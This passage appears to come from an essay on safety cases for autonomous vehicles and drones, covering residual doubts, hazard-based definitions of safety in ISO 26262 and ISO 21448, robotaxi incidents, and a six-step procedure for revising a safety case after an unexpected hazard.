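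That third doubt also applies to practically every claim in every safety case, so reviewers can't use it to decide where to look. Gohar and colleagues suggest more data for epistemic doubts and larger margins for aleatoric ones, but they offer no remedy for ontological ones. A team can make the doubt more useful by describing an effect, such as "unless anything at all prevents the drone from recognising an obstacle until it is 5 metres away". Engineers can then limit the drone's speed so that it stops within 5 metres, without having to think of glass roofs. They would still have to deal separately with obstacles that the drone never recognises.

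The taxonomy is also a list, so it may be incomplete too. Gohar and colleagues based it on only six safety arguments from ten papers, and they warn that fixed categories could make reviewers less creative in identifying new kinds of doubt.

### Recording the doubts that remain

Eliminative argumentation tries to refute every defeater, or reason why a claim could be false. In *Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach to safety cases, developers make a positive argument that the system is safe, and reviewers use defeaters to challenge it. The argument should be *indefeasible*, which means that people have examined the doubts so thoroughly that they don't expect new information to change the decision.

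Some doubts usually remain after this process. The developers record them as *residual doubts* and have to justify accepting the risk from each one and from all of them together. In the drone's safety case, the unforeseen phenomenon would be a residual doubt. Recording it is more honest than claiming that all hazards have been identified, and lets whoever approves the drone see which risk they are accepting.

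But developers can't estimate the size of this doubt from its description; they would need a limit on its consequences or a failure rate from service. Requiring an indefeasible argument, meaning one that no new information would overturn, raises a similar problem, because a team that expects no surprises may only lack imagination. Independent reviewers reduce this danger, especially if they have different training and a reason to find fault.

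### Definitions of safety that depend on identified hazards

Koopman and Widen argue that the problem starts with how standards define safety. Under ISO 26262, car makers typically identify hazards, analyse the risk of each, reduce each risk until none is unreasonable, and then consider the car safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks or to consider harm from a car that behaves as designed. ISO 21448 extends this approach to cars without faults, but it too concentrates on dangerous behaviour by a single vehicle.

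Some of the incidents they describe fit these definitions badly. In San Francisco, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network, and a group of robotaxis stopped on a street that had nothing to do with the event. The city's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. A stopped car may satisfy a safety case that considers only collisions and still delay an ambulance.

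Koopman and Widen also object to limiting a safety case to a "given environment". A human driver can decide that a road is too icy, but a driverless car has to make this judgement itself. They would therefore remove the phrase and require acceptable safety in whatever environment the car meets, even if all it can do there is reduce the risk. They define safety as meeting a set of constraints, which can include limits on total risk, obedience to traffic law and protection for vulnerable groups.

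A defender of the present standards could reply that an assessor can check a risk target but not a promise about every possible environment. The target also covers unlisted hazards if the company counts harm from every cause and field feedback corrects errors in the estimate. Lewis and colleagues accepted a similar compromise for reactors.

This defence is convincing about the list itself. Koopman and Widen's proposal keeps hazard analysis, risk limits and field feedback, so it offers no better test for omissions. It does improve on present definitions by making the developer responsible for what happens outside the declared domain. If a definition covers only the listed conditions, a company that had not listed smoke could say that a crash in smoke was outside the scope of its safety case. Koopman and Widen report that one robotaxi company tried to portray an accident as an unforeseeable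 freak event after its car struck a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. Engineers could have foreseen the need to locate an injured person before moving the car.

Field feedback also reveals some hazards only when they hurt somebody, a harm that a risk target can obscure. The people hurt may be pedestrians, who never agreed to take part in the test. This is a good reason to start with few cars at low speeds and to investigate near misses as seriously as crashes.

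### When a surprise should change the list

Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to examine every potentially important new accident sequence or warning sign with the study's methods, and other experts to review the result. A car company could respond to a surprise in a similar way:

1. **Keep the evidence.** The company saves the raw sensor data from every crash, near miss and failed indicator, including those it cannot explain.
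2. **Limit the danger.** It restricts speed, places or times until it understands the cause, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways.
3. **Check the list.** Engineers establish whether the condition was missing or the car mishandled one that was already listed.
4. **Repeat the analysis.** If they add smoke, they also look for dangerous combinations of smoke with older entries and re-examine earlier failures that they blamed on something else.
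5. **Revise the safety case.** They review every claim that relied on the old list, including the estimate of the remaining risk.
6. **Tell others.** The company informs the regulator and proposes the new entry for the shared taxonomies.

A company could easily neglect the fifth step, because the problem seems solved once engineers have repaired the car. Suppose a safety case claims that unlisted conditions cause at most one dangerous event per million miles, and the cars have four such events in their first million miles. If the claim were true, the chance of four or more would be only about 2%. The company should withdraw the claim even if it has fixed all four problems, because its search for hazards was evidently worse than it thought. It should also find out why the search missed those four conditions, since it may have missed others for the same reason.
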